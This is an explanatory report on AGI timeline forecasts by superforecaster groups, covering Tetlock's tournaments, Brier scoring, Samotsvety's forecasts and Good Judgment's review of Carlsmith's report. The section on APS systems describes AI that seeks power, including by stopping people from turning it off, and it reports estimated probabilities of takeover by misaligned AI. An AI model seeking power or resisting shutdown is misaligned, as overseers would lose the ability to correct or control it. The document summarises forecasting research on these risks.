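# AGI timeline forecasts by professional superforecaster teams

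## What is a superforecaster, and how does anyone put a probability on AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. People disagree about when it will arrive and what would count as its arrival, and those who have to plan for it have turned to forecasters with a proven record, among others. The best known of these forecasters are superforecasters, people whose forecasts were among the most accurate in a scored tournament. Since 2022, several groups of superforecasters, and some groups with comparable records but without the title, have published probabilities and dates for AGI, and the dates differ by decades. To interpret them, readers need some idea of how the forecasters earned their reputation and what a forecaster is claiming by giving "a median date of 2040".

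### Tetlock's tournaments

The term "superforecaster" goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. As Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, all of which events could prove right or wrong, and waited for the outcomes. His results, published in 2005, showed that the specialists were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues later acknowledged in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the experts had little incentive to perform at their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and nobody won or lost in public.

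A second test supplied the incentive. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups compete to forecast world events. Each group recruited its own volunteers and submitted daily probabilities. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the University of Pennsylvania's entry, the Good Judgment Project. By the end of the second year it was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*).

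The superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, after the first year of the tournament described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). Mellers and colleagues put them into five teams of 12. Some of the experts the project consulted expected this to fail. If the ranking reflected luck, the top forecasters would fall back towards the average the next year. The new teams beat every other group by a wide margin, and Mellers and colleagues saw no such decline. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, however, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected by chance.

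It is less clear why superforecasters did so well. Effort was certainly part of the reason. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the best forecasters in the tournament also scored higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. The project's leaders also credited teamwork and a training module of about 45 minutes on probabilistic reasoning. A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, disputes the role of teamwork and training, though not the superforecasters' accuracy. After it controlled for other variables, such as how participants chose to respond, the effects of teams and training on underlying ability shrank or vanished, and in some cases reversed.

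Over four years the volunteers answered about 500 questions, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021). Two examples are whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by 30 September 2011 and whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before 10 May 2014. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Kokotajlo adds that the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Nobody in the tournament had to predict when a technology decades away would arrive, and how far the superforecasters' skill carries over to long horizons and to AI is contested.

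In September 2011, forecasters had to judge whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, the base rate for such events in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone. The initial 20% estimate may still have been right, but a single outcome can't settle that, so the tournament's conclusions are based on hundreds of questions.

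### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts can be scored only if they are stated as numbers. Experts prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", but Tetlock told a conference hosted by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) in June that this phrase can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them will occur. Across 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people, Moore and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%. But when forecasters said they were 100% sure early in the life of a question, they were right only about 70% of the time.

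Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. A forecaster who knew that 30% of all questions resolve "yes" could answer 30% to every one and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would be useless. Forecasters also need resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the superforecasters' advantage to resolution.

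The Brier score combines the two in one figure. For each question, take the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and square it. Then average over the questions. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Suppose that Anna and Ben forecast the same three events, of which only the first takes place:

| Outcome | Anna's forecast | Anna's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
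|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Did not happen (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Did not happen (0) | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Brier score (average) | | 0.097 | | 0.27 |

Ben loses badly because his one confident miss outweighs his two perfect answers. He would have done better to say 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. The rule also rewards honesty, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

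IARPA's tournament used an older form of the score, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no". It runs from 0 to 2, and on a yes-or-no question it is exactly double the figure above. In the second year, superforecasters scored 0.25 with forecasts made in the first week of a question and 0.07 with those made in the last week. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 and 0.26. Superforecasters were therefore about as accurate in the first week as the others were in the last, when most of the news was already available.

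### How teams pool their judgments

Members of a superforecaster team share articles, explain their reasoning and criticize each other's arguments, but each normally enters a separate probability and can revise it at any time. A formula then combines these probabilities. The Good Judgment Project's best formula gave more weight to some forecasters, discounted older forecasts, and then "extremized" the result by pushing the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1.

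That last step accounts for differences in the forecasters' evidence, which an average ignores. If five people each arrive at 70% from partly different evidence, someone who had all the evidence would probably be surer than 70%. A simple way to correct for this is to turn the probability into odds (70% is 7 to 3, or 2.33), raise the odds to some power above 1, and convert back. With a power of 2, chosen here only for illustration, 70% becomes 84%. Tetlock and colleagues attribute a gain of 35% over plain averaging to the statistical pooling, and roughly 10% each to training and to working in teams or markets. The size of the adjustment should depend on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Most AGI forecasters read the same public evidence, so the argument for adjusting their average at all seems weaker. Groups that forecast AGI tend to use plainer summaries, such as the median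 answer or the geometric mean of odds.

### Two ways to state a forecast of AGI

A probability of AGI expresses a degree of belief, which forecasters base on indirect evidence because there are no earlier cases to count. They did well in the tournament by starting from a base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. For AGI, the choice of base rate is debatable. A forecaster might look at how often ambitious technologies have arrived in a given span of years, or project the growth of computing power to some threshold, such as an estimate of what the human brain uses. If this reasoning led to, say, a constant 3% chance each year, the chance that AGI arrives within *n* years would be 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 26% after ten years and passes 50% in the twenty-third.

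A forecaster can give the probability that AGI will arrive within a set period, such as "26% within ten years", or the year by which it will have arrived with a set probability. If that probability is 50%, the year is the forecaster's median date, by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Both kinds of forecast come from a distribution that assigns to every year the probability that AGI has arrived by then, and neither describes the whole distribution. Two forecasters may share a median of 2045 while one puts 2% and the other 20% on AGI by 2030, and for anyone making plans for this decade, that difference matters more than the shared median.

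Medians hold a further trap, because some forecasters think that AGI may never come, or not in any period worth discussing. Survey designers and forecasters sometimes deal with this by asking for a date on the assumption that AGI does arrive before some limit, such as 2100. The answer is a conditional median. Take an invented forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100:

| Year | Probability of AGI by then | Same, assuming AGI arrives by 2100 |
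|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 17% |
| 2040 | 30% | 50% |
| 2070 | 50% | 83% |
| 2100 | 60% | 100% |

The right-hand column is the middle one divided by 0.6. This forecaster's median date is 2070, but the conditional median is 2040, thirty years earlier. The gap is wider for forecasters who think AGI is less likely. A forecaster who gave AGI only a 40% chance by 2100 would have no median date in this century, but could still report a conditional median that sounds imminent. Anyone who compares one group's conditional date with another's unconditional date is likely to see a false disagreement or miss a real one.

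### Which AGI?

Forecasts also differ in the event they predict. Some concern one or more tests that an AI system must pass. Forecasting websites favour these because someone has to be able to decide when the question is settled. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that such criteria narrow the target and so probably make the forecast dates earlier. Other forecasts concern the ability to do any human job, often with a limit on cost. The limit matters because a system that could do an accountant's work, but at ten times an accountant's salary, would replace nobody. The most demanding forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy or society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. That effect depends on adoption as well as invention, and adoption can be slow. American manufacturing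 took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector.

A date for AGI is close to meaningless without its definition, because different definitions can produce dates decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues add that even under a single definition, the framing of the question can move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

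### The forecasters

Strictly, a superforecaster is someone Good Judgment Inc, the commercial successor to Tetlock and Mellers's project, has designated as one. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* counts nearly 200, including people who qualified later through the company's public forecasting site. The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, recruits superforecasters to forecast alongside subject experts, first in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and since 2025 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

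Samotsvety is a small independent team, founded mainly by Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, that won the 2020 and 2021 seasons of the forecasting competition CSET-Foretell, later called INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists 16 members, eight of whom hold Good Judgment's superforecaster designation. The three founders do not, but they all rank among INFER's most accurate forecasters. Lifland also works at the AI Futures Project with Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 review of Tetlock's evidence. The project derives its dates from explicit models of AI progress. It is more a group of AI specialists than a superforecaster panel, though some members have strong forecasting records. Forecasts from all these groups are usually compared with those on Metaculus, a public website that pools predictions from anyone who wants to make one.

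## What has Samotsvety forecast, and how did it reach its numbers?

Samotsvety has published two forecasts of AGI, in September 2022 and January 2023. In the January forecast, eight members gave an average 31% chance of AGI by 2030, and their median dates averaged 2041. The group published each member's answers, so anyone can recompute its figures and see how much they depend on how the answers are combined.

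### The team and its record

The group takes its name from a Soviet rock band. Its three founders began as a team on CSET-Foretell and later invited others to join. Lifland wrote for Samotsvety in September 2022 that they looked for accurate forecasters who made sensible comments. They found most of them on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that anyone can join, and a few on INFER and Metaculus. Others came through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement see AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, so this tilt could affect the group's forecasts.

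INFER ranks teams by relative Brier score, which compares a team's accuracy with other people's on the same questions. A score below zero is better than the crowd's. The founders' team scored −0.912 in 2020 and −3.259 in 2021, according to Samotsvety, while the runners-up scored −0.062 and −0.889. Twelve of the 16 members also list their Brier scores on Good Judgment Open, and all twelve beat the median by 18% to 37%. The INFER results are stronger evidence, because a good record on Good Judgment Open was one of the main ways into the group.

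Most of this record concerns events a few months away. *Eli Lifland*, a page of scores on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site (formerly INFER), lists questions such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 and whether Nvidia would acquire the chip designer Arm by March of that year. Lifland beat the crowd on both. The group has also written about its misses. In a blog post, a member reviews a forecast that gave an 81% chance of the US Supreme Court overturning a North Carolina ruling in *Moore v. Harper*. The court upheld the ruling, and the member blames the choice of base rate and other errors rather than bad luck.

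Members talk on Slack and meet on Saturdays. The journalist Dylan Matthews sat in on a meeting for Vox, and (Roughly) Daily's *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it’s about the future* includes an extract from his article. The question that day was whether China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030, and everyone gave a probability, ranging from 8% to 24%.

By Lifland's count, about five of the forecasters had some expertise in AI in 2022, though the bar was fairly low. Lifland had done some research on the robustness of AI systems as an undergraduate and had then worked at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to open-ended reasoning. Alex Lyzhov was a doctoral student in machine learning. Other members worked in finance, public health or economics. Molly Hickman worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and Juan Cambeiro at Metaculus, two organisations whose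 forecasts people often compare with Samotsvety's. Most members had read or at least skimmed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. This gave them more background than a typical forecaster, but it also meant that the same document partly shaped their opinions.

### The September 2022 forecasts

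Samotsvety made the 2022 forecasts in response to two requests. A reader of Lifland's review of *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, asked for the group's numbers on AI. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, sent three questions about AGI and its risks. Eleven members responded to Lifland's survey.

The foundation defined AGI as AI that transforms the world about as profoundly, "in economic terms or otherwise", as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour. Most forecasters would call this transformative AI. In the survey, members also answered a question about transformative AI under that name, on the assumption that no catastrophe came first.

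| Question | All 11 members | Five members not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |

Because the definitions of AGI and transformative AI were so similar, the assumption about catastrophes probably explains most of the gap between 73% and 81%. If so, the ratio of the two figures (0.90) implies that the group saw roughly a 10% chance that a catastrophe would stop AI from reaching that level this century.

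Lifland calculated separate figures for the five members to reduce concern about in-group bias, since members who had joined from effective altruism might have brought its beliefs about AI with them. The evidence for this is mixed on dates, as the five gave AGI a lower chance within 20 years than the whole group did, but a higher one by 2100. They differed far more on danger, putting the chance of an AI takeover at 14%, against 25% for the whole group. Because the five are also among the eleven, the table understates how far they differed from the other six. The comparison is also limited because the five had discussed AI with the rest of the group, and Lifland notes that several had become more involved in effective altruism since joining.

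To combine the answers, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The group had also dropped the extremes in March 2022, when it estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear attack on London. Without this trimming, one very confident person can change the result substantially. Suppose four people say 50% and a fifth says 99.5%. Their odds are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 199, and the geometric mean is 2.88, or a probability of 74%. The plain average would be 60%. Dropping the highest and lowest answers brings the result back to 50%. This protects the group against a careless or eccentric member, but it also discards the answer of anyone who has good reason to be confident. If Lifland trimmed the five-member subgroup's answers in the same way, each of its figures comes from only three people.

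The post gives the group's 2022 forecasts but does not explain them, because the members did not have time to write up their reasons.

### The January 2023 forecast

Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, then asked for updated numbers for a review of AI timelines. The group met on 21 January 2023, and Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published the results three days later in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*.

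This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which human judges try in good faith to identify the AI and human participants try in good faith to show that they are human. The human participants would be people who answer knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and who can consult experts. The AI would pass if at least half of the judges each rated it as more human than at least a third of the human participants.

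Yagudin and colleagues conceded that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become enormously capable and valuable, so they told members to interpret the definition "in spirit" rather than literally. In the comments on the post, a reader called aogara raised the opposite problem: an AI could pass the test and still have little economic effect, because of regulation or because it cost more than human labour. Yagudin replied that reading the definition in spirit took care of such cases. Aogara answered that people treat AGI as a single thing when its economic effects and its dangers may arrive separately. Reading the definition in spirit does stop odd details of the test from driving the numbers, but it also removes the main advantage of a test, that people can agree on whether an AI has passed. Two members with different ideas of the "spirit" could have given dates for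 different events.

The eight members who submitted forecasts gave these answers, listed by median date. The answers are anonymous, and the post's numbering skips F2.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | Odds for 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 0.639 | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F6 | 40% | 0.667 | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F5 | 35% | 0.538 | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
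| F7 | 33% | 0.493 | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F3 | 28% | 0.389 | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 0.351 | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F8 | 20% | 0.250 | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 0.299 | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| Mean | 31% | | 63% | 81% | 2041 |

F1 and F6 gave the earliest median dates, but neither could name a year by which AGI would be 90% likely, because both put the chance that it ever arrives at between 80% and 90%. They thought an unrelated catastrophe might permanently prevent it.

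The members also gave the year by which they thought AGI was 10% likely. These years averaged 2026, and F4, F5 and F6 all said 2025.

Some members still gave substantial weight to base rates such as Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened from how long it has gone without happening. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *k* years is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). If the count starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave AI research its name, then 67 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2022. The rule then gives a chance of 8/76, or 11%, by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 53% by 2100. A different starting year would change these figures, and members may have used other versions of the method. Still, the group's average for 2030 is nearly three times as high, so most of it must come from something other than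 this base rate. Yagudin and colleagues write that the group was relying more on direct questions, such as how AI would progress year by year and how likely a slowdown was.

The January figures are higher than those of September 2022. In the earlier survey, the group gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042, whereas the later median dates suggest about 50% by then. The group attributed the rise mainly to further thought, its move away from base rates, and experience with new AI systems. But the definition of AGI had also changed, from an economic transformation to a test of ability. A system could pass the test years before businesses adopted it widely enough to transform the economy, so some of the apparent rise may reflect the easier definition.

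### Combining the eight answers

The geometric mean of eight numbers is the eighth root of their product. For 2030, multiplying the eight odds in the table gives about 0.00115, whose eighth root is 0.429. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, 0.429/1.429 = 0.30, or 30%. The plain average of the eight probabilities is 30.5%, which the group rounded to 31%.

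Some forecasters favour the geometric mean of odds because the group's forecast then updates exactly as each member's does. If every member learns something that should double the odds of AGI, the geometric mean doubles too. A plain average of probabilities generally lacks this property. For this forecast the choice hardly matters, because the eight answers are close together. Even the 2022 rule of dropping the highest and lowest would change the result only from 30.0% to 30.4%.

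The eight median dates, in order, are 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060. Their median is 2038. Their mean is 2041, but would be 2037 without the two latest dates. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical member thought.

The group's median date for AGI is the year when its members' pooled probability reaches 50%, which neither figure quite measures. A straight line between the averages for 2030 and 2050 crosses 50% in about 2042. David Atkinson, who was updating Epoch's review, did the calculation more carefully and described it in a comment on the post. Atkinson fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each member's answers and then combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds. This gave 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with a median date of 2043. The figure for 2100 is probably too high as a summary of the group's views, because a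 gamma distribution assumes that AGI will arrive eventually, which F1 and F6 doubted.

Atkinson's version is probably why 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AGI forecasts from a careers-advice charity, puts Samotsvety at about 28% by 2030, when the group's own post gives 30% or 31% depending on the method. The review also lists the forecast under Metaculus's four-part definition of AGI, which includes robotic manipulation. This is a larger discrepancy, because Samotsvety's members were forecasting the adversarial Turing test, which involves no robotics.

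The 95% range around the group's average median date runs from 2024 to 2059. It measures how much the members disagreed and is a poor guide to how uncertain each of them was. The formula behind it also assumes that the answers spread evenly around the mean, but most cluster in the 2030s and two are far later. As a result, the range starts in 2024 even though no member gave a median date before 2034. For the year by which AGI would be 90% likely, the same formula produces a range that starts in 2008.

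### How far the group trusted its numbers

Yagudin and colleagues caution that the group earned its record mostly on geopolitical and technological questions due to resolve within a year. That record cannot show whether the members can judge events decades away well. A reader asked in the comments whether the group was also making short-term AI forecasts, since these would help people decide how much weight to give its long-term ones. Yagudin replied that some expectations about the next generation of language models had been recorded privately, but did not intend to publish them on the forum.

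The forecasts may also be biased because members chose whether to submit one, and those who consider AI important may have been more likely to do so. They might know more about AI, but they might also expect more from it. Any bias is probably toward earlier AGI dates, but nobody can estimate its size without the views of the members who didn't take part. The 2022 survey isn't an independent check, because nearly the same people answered both times.

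The forecast for 2030 also depends on peace over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply and slow AI development. The group thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if no such conflict occurred, though it called this estimate highly uncertain. If that is a relative increase, it raises 31% to about 37%. The difference would then imply that the group put the chance of a conflict at about one in six or higher. One in six would be enough if a conflict made AGI by 2030 impossible, but the chance would have to be higher if a conflict only made it less likely. One in six is in the upper part of the range that Matthews later heard at the Saturday meeting, although the question there was about Chinese control of the island, a more extreme outcome than a blockade.

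### No new AGI date since January 2023

Samotsvety has not published another group forecast of when AGI will arrive. As of May 2026, the group's list of projects included no later AGI forecast, and its latest blog post was from October 2024. The group's 2041 date predates GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and every model since. Anyone who cites it as the group's current view is assuming that later progress has not changed the members' minds. Lifland, at least, has since published new dates with the AI Futures Project.

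The October 2024 post provides some indirect evidence. In it, Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of various catastrophes killing more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. Six members answered the question about AI, with probabilities of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of odds is 9.7%, just over half the plain average of 17%, because the two lowest forecasts pull it down sharply.

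One member explained their reasoning by giving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, about a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. They put the chance of AI causing that many deaths in a year at 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it did not. Together these give 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, which matches the highest answer in the group. Superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI, so this person presumably gave AGI a better than 40% chance by late 2034. The other members' comments on AI include no dates or probabilities for its arrival, though one wrote that superintelligence was coming "soon".

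## What did generalist superforecasters say about AGI in 2022 and 2023?

Two larger panels of superforecasters also forecast AGI in 2022 and 2023, and both put it later than Samotsvety did. They were mainly generalists, who had earned the title by being accurate across many subjects rather than by knowing about AI. In May 2023, Good Judgment's panel gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Superforecasters from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave it 13% by 2070. The figures depend heavily on what counts as AGI. Good Judgment's panel thought AI better than the best humans at some powerful tasks, such as scientific research, was 80% likely to be feasible by 2070, twice the probability it gave AGI.

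### Good Judgment's project

The project began with the Future Fund, a grant-making programme of the FTX Foundation. In September 2022 the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its mind about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It wanted superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment to check its decisions, as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people". The fund also prompted a superforecaster review of Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk, which Samotsvety had discussed in its meetings. FTX went bankrupt that November. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, took over the project with a $231,000 contract that also covered forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

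Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI. In September 2022, each reviewed the report alone and gave a probability for each step of its argument. They then moved to a shared platform, where 12 more superforecasters joined them and they could all question one another's views. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, so the panel had seen a stronger AI system than Samotsvety had in January. The published figures are the medians of each person's latest forecast as of that round. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) presented the results that October and linked to the individual reviews, 17 of which are public.

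For the panel, AGI would exist once a computer program could do any human's job for $25 an hour or less. The definition came from the Future Fund, which had also sent Samotsvety its questions in September 2022 and had published its own probabilities. These three sets of forecasts can therefore go side by side, which is rare for AGI:

| AGI by | Good Judgment's panel, May 2023 | Samotsvety, September 2022 | Future Fund, September 2022 |
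|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 12% | 32% | 20% |
| 2070 | 40% | – | – |
| 2100 | 60% | 73% | 60% |

Samotsvety's first figure covers the 20 years after its survey, ending a few months before 2043. It is nearly three times the Good Judgment panel's figure, although that panel answered eight months later and had more evidence of rapid progress. The definition can't explain much of the difference. The two groups disagreed about AI, even though half of Samotsvety's members hold Good Judgment's superforecaster title.

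The panel and the fund agreed on the probability of AGI by 2100 but not on how it was spread over the century. Nick Beckstead, whose personal estimates the fund used, put about twice as much probability on each year at the start of the period as on each year at its end. Beckstead expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades but was less sure about progress after that, which made AGI, if it came at all, more likely to come while progress was still fast. The panel's medians instead rise by about 0.6 percentage points a year up to 2043, by 1.0 a year from then until 2070, and by 0.7 a year after that, which makes the middle of the century the most likely period for AGI.

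The panel did not publish a median date, but a straight line between its figures for 2070 and 2100 reaches 50% in 2085. The panel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is about 2060, when a similar line reaches 30%, half of that total.

### 40% for AGI, 80% for "APS" systems

The 80% figure belongs to the first step of the report that the panel was reviewing. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues in six steps that AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The first is that it will become possible and financially feasible to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They have three properties:

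- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** The model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, for example by getting more computing power or by stopping people from turning the system off.

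Carlsmith deliberately set this bar below AGI. A system can pass it without doing everything people do, and he acknowledges that the definition probably includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone. He estimated a 65% chance that systems meeting the definition would be feasible by 2070, so the panel reviewing his report expected faster progress on this question than he did.

Much of the gap between 40% and 80% may come from the phrase "some set of tasks". An AI that outperforms the best scientists and strategists is an APS system if it also plans and understands power, but it isn't AGI until programs can also replace nurses and electricians. Price also matters, because "financially feasible" could describe a system that only a government or large company can afford, whereas AGI has to compete with a worker paid $25 an hour.

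The APS question was also about whether anyone *could* build such a system, whereas AGI forecasts are about whether one will actually exist. This difference probably explains little, because the panel gave a 90% chance that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems once they were feasible. It evidently did not expect them to go unbuilt for lack of interest.

The definition of AGI doesn't mention planning or strategic awareness, which APS systems must have, but a set of programs that can do every human job can also run a company or plan a military campaign. Almost any AGI would therefore presumably qualify as an APS system, or contain one. If so, the panel's figures imply that even if APS systems are feasible by 2070, the chance that AGI exists by then is only 40/80, or one in two. That is defensible, because if APS systems first became feasible in the 2060s, AGI might easily take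 another decade.

The panel gave AGI a 60% chance by 2100, which is still less than the 80% it gave APS systems by 2070. A delay of a decade or so doesn't explain this gap. Taken at face value, the two forecasts imply at least a 20% chance that APS systems are feasible by 2070 and AGI still doesn't exist in 2100. For three decades, people would be able to build machines that surpass the best humans at powerful tasks, possibly including research and engineering, but those machines wouldn't help anyone automate the rest of the economy at a competitive price. A war, an international ban or robots that stay expensive could cause this. It could also happen if the first APS systems excelled only at something narrow, such as hacking and persuasion. It isn't absurd to give this scenario a 20% chance, but it requires a long and rather specific delay.

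The Future Fund's full definition of AGI, which Samotsvety had used, is even broader because it also counts an equally profound transformation in which people keep some of the jobs. The fund thought that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would probably qualify. Under that clause, many APS systems would count as AGI or would soon lead to it.

Carlsmith says in a footnote that the two figures are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but that whether the difference justifies so large a gap is a separate question. This seems right. The definitions explain why AGI should have the lower probability, and perhaps most of the gap in 2070, but they don't easily explain the figure for 2100.

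The context of the questions may have contributed to the difference. The panel answered the APS question as the first step of a long argument, in a report that gave its author's probability and cited several other forecasts of advanced AI, while the AGI questions were asked on their own. People can give different answers about much the same event when they are asked about it in a different way, and the Forecasting Research Institute found signs of this among its own superforecasters.

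### How much did AI expertise matter?

Along with the results, Carlsmith published the probabilities that the 21 reviewers gave in September 2022, before they had discussed the report with each other. Their answers on whether APS systems would be feasible by 2070 were:

| | Ten with AI expertise | Eleven without |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in order (%) | 9, 10, 35, 67.5, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 91.5 | 5, 15, 20, 35, 60, 60, 60, 85, 90, 90, 90 |
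| Median | 75% | 60% |
| Mean | 62% | 55% |

The forecasters with expertise had the higher median, but this is weak evidence that knowing about AI leads people to expect AGI sooner. The difference is 15 points between the medians but only 7 between the means. A randomly chosen forecaster with expertise would have given a higher figure than one from the other group 58% of the time (counting a tie as half), compared with 50% if neither group tended to give higher figures. Samples of ten and eleven are too small to establish a difference of that size.

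Both groups were divided. Seven of the 21 reviewers answered 35% or less, and the other 14 answered 60% or more. Three of the ten reviewers with AI expertise and four of the eleven without it gave low answers, so expertise does little to explain the split. One forecaster from each group gave a probability below 10%, which Carlsmith had written in 2021 would seem "weirdly confident".

Differing definitions may again explain some of the spread. One reviewer with expertise gave two forecasts for each question, because the answer depended on how to interpret "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged the two to get the 91.5%. Others presumably chose one interpretation without saying so.

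By May 2023 the median for APS systems, with the 12 newcomers included, had risen from 67.5% to 80%. The division also makes the final medians harder to interpret, because a median can hide two camps and exaggerate the gap between two questions. Suppose that 16 members of a panel of 33 give both APS systems and AGI an 80% chance by 2070, another 16 give both a 40% chance, and the last member gives APS systems 80% and AGI 40%. The panel's medians would be 80% and 40%, although only one member sees any difference between the two events. The real panel was surely not like that, but only medians were published for AGI, so nobody outside the project can tell how many members thought APS systems more likely than AGI.

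The panel's medians were not always consistent with each other. Multiplying its medians for the six steps of Carlsmith's argument gives a 0.2% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, but when the forecasters estimated that chance directly, their median was 1%. Both figures are below Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, mainly because the panel disagreed with Carlsmith about what would happen once APS systems existed. Later timelines don't explain the difference, since the panel thought such systems were more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did.

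### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, produced a second set of AGI forecasts from superforecasters. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed long-term risks in teams and made forecasts, which they could update until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. To encourage accuracy on distant questions, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. About 30 superforecasters answered each AGI question, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Their median probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed was 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

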